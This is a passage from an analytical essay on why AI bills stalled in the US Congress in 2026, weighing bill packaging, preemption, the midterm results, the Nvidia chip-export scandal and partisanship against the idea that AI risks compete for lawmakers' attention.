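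Combining a popular measure with an unpopular one can pass both or defeat both. Suppose a chamber of 100 members needs 51 votes to pass a bill. Ninety members support a child-safety bill, 40 of those also support preemption, and the other ten members support neither. In separate votes, child safety would pass and preemption would fail, so leaders who want preemption allow a vote only on a package of the two. The package starts with 40 votes and needs 11 more from the 50 members who want child safety but dislike preemption. If 11 agree, both measures pass. If only ten agree, both fail, even though 90 members support the child-safety bill.

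When a child-safety bill fails in this way, leaders are blocking it to get something else, and all 90 supporters may care about it as much as before. Campaigners might still think that members have lost interest because of some newer AI danger.

A legislative package can also hurt a concern if it passes. State laws cover chatbots, hiring and other present harms, and Congress could broadly preempt them, canceling many, in exchange for federal rules on catastrophic risk. People worried about bias would then lose protections because of a deal over someone else's concern, even if press coverage of bias had not fallen. Buolamwini's complaint that legislative attention is being diverted is more convincing as a warning about such deals than as a description of what lawmakers discuss.

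Preemption can also hurt people worried about catastrophe. Anthropic's draft would have overridden California's law on the most advanced models. According to Lau and colleagues, safety advocates criticized the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Anthropic responded that it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds for blocking a model.

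Some proposals addressed AI's dangers separately. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two Democratic plans that came out on the same Wednesday. One would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The other, from the top Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, was a framework for "catastrophic" risks. Two offices had evidently been working at the same time, as the idea of parallel processing in Congress predicts, but neither plan had to compete for a floor vote yet.

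### Where negotiations stood in December 2026

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Rijo (2026) wrote in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to preempt state laws on AI and privacy.

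Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that Democrats had not settled on an AI bill or agreed on a select committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select committee, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea. It was unclear whether the earlier talks on child safety and preemption would continue in any form.

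Another AI issue had meanwhile taken up much of Congress's attention. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the company's dealings with China led members of both parties to demand investigations and tighter controls on AI chip exports. They were trying to put the controls in the annual defense bill, which made chip exports the AI concern with the clearest chance of a vote before January. The issue met most of Kingdon's conditions because the scandal had a recognizable culprit and a must-pass bill was already available.

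Chip controls may have displaced other AI measures in the last weeks of the session, but Cruz and Klobuchar's talks had stalled a month before the scandal began. Democrats also kept promising to address other subjects. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks members' plans to investigate AI companies, data centers, government surveillance and online platforms, among other things. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 4, 2026) described an agenda that extended beyond the chip scandal. These are promises of hearings and bills, so Democrats have not yet had to choose which subjects get floor time.

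### Partisanship as another explanation

According to Lau and colleagues, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Party politics could explain why the bills stalled, even if AI risks don't compete for lawmakers' attention. Republicans controlled both chambers, and most of the members demanding action were Democrats. President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" and blamed the left for rising concern about AI and data centers. On September 29, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety.

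The parties also seem to disagree about AI itself. In the 33 parliaments, party families differed little in how much they discussed AI and work. But radical-left parties called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear view, while conservative, liberal and radical-right parties called it an opportunity in at least 80% of theirs. A conservative who resists a bill on workplace AI may have given the bill plenty of attention and concluded that it would slow growth.

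But the division was often between Republican leaders and some of their own members, not just between Republicans and Democrats. Kennedy, whose kill-switch bill failed, is a Republican. So is Josh Hawley. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act also had sponsors from both parties.

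Support from both parties was not enough on other AI-related subjects either. In June the House "overwhelmingly approved" a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), but its future was uncertain because the Senate had different versions of some of the measures. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes one dispute over whether social media companies should have a duty of care. The package's future was already uncertain more than two months before Coxon's post, so the extinction warnings can't have been the original cause.

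Partisanship therefore explains better than displacement does why AI safety bills stalled in September, but only partly. The president's opposition, the leaders' priorities, and disagreements within and between the chambers about how strict the rules should be also mattered a great deal. The few days left before the election made all of these obstacles harder to overcome.

The new Congress will provide a partial test. If Republican control was the main obstacle, bills on both catastrophic risk and present harms should advance in 2027. If AI bills mainly compete with one another, progress on one danger should come with delays for the others. But the new Congress will also have two years of floor time instead of a few days, so faster progress would not prove that the change of party caused it.

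Democrats will also need Republican votes. Ending debate on a contested bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, four more than Democrats have. If every member voted, overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them. A researcher who counts only enacted laws can't tell whether a bill failed because of a veto or because Congress was busy with other bills, and should record where each AI bill stopped and who stopped it.
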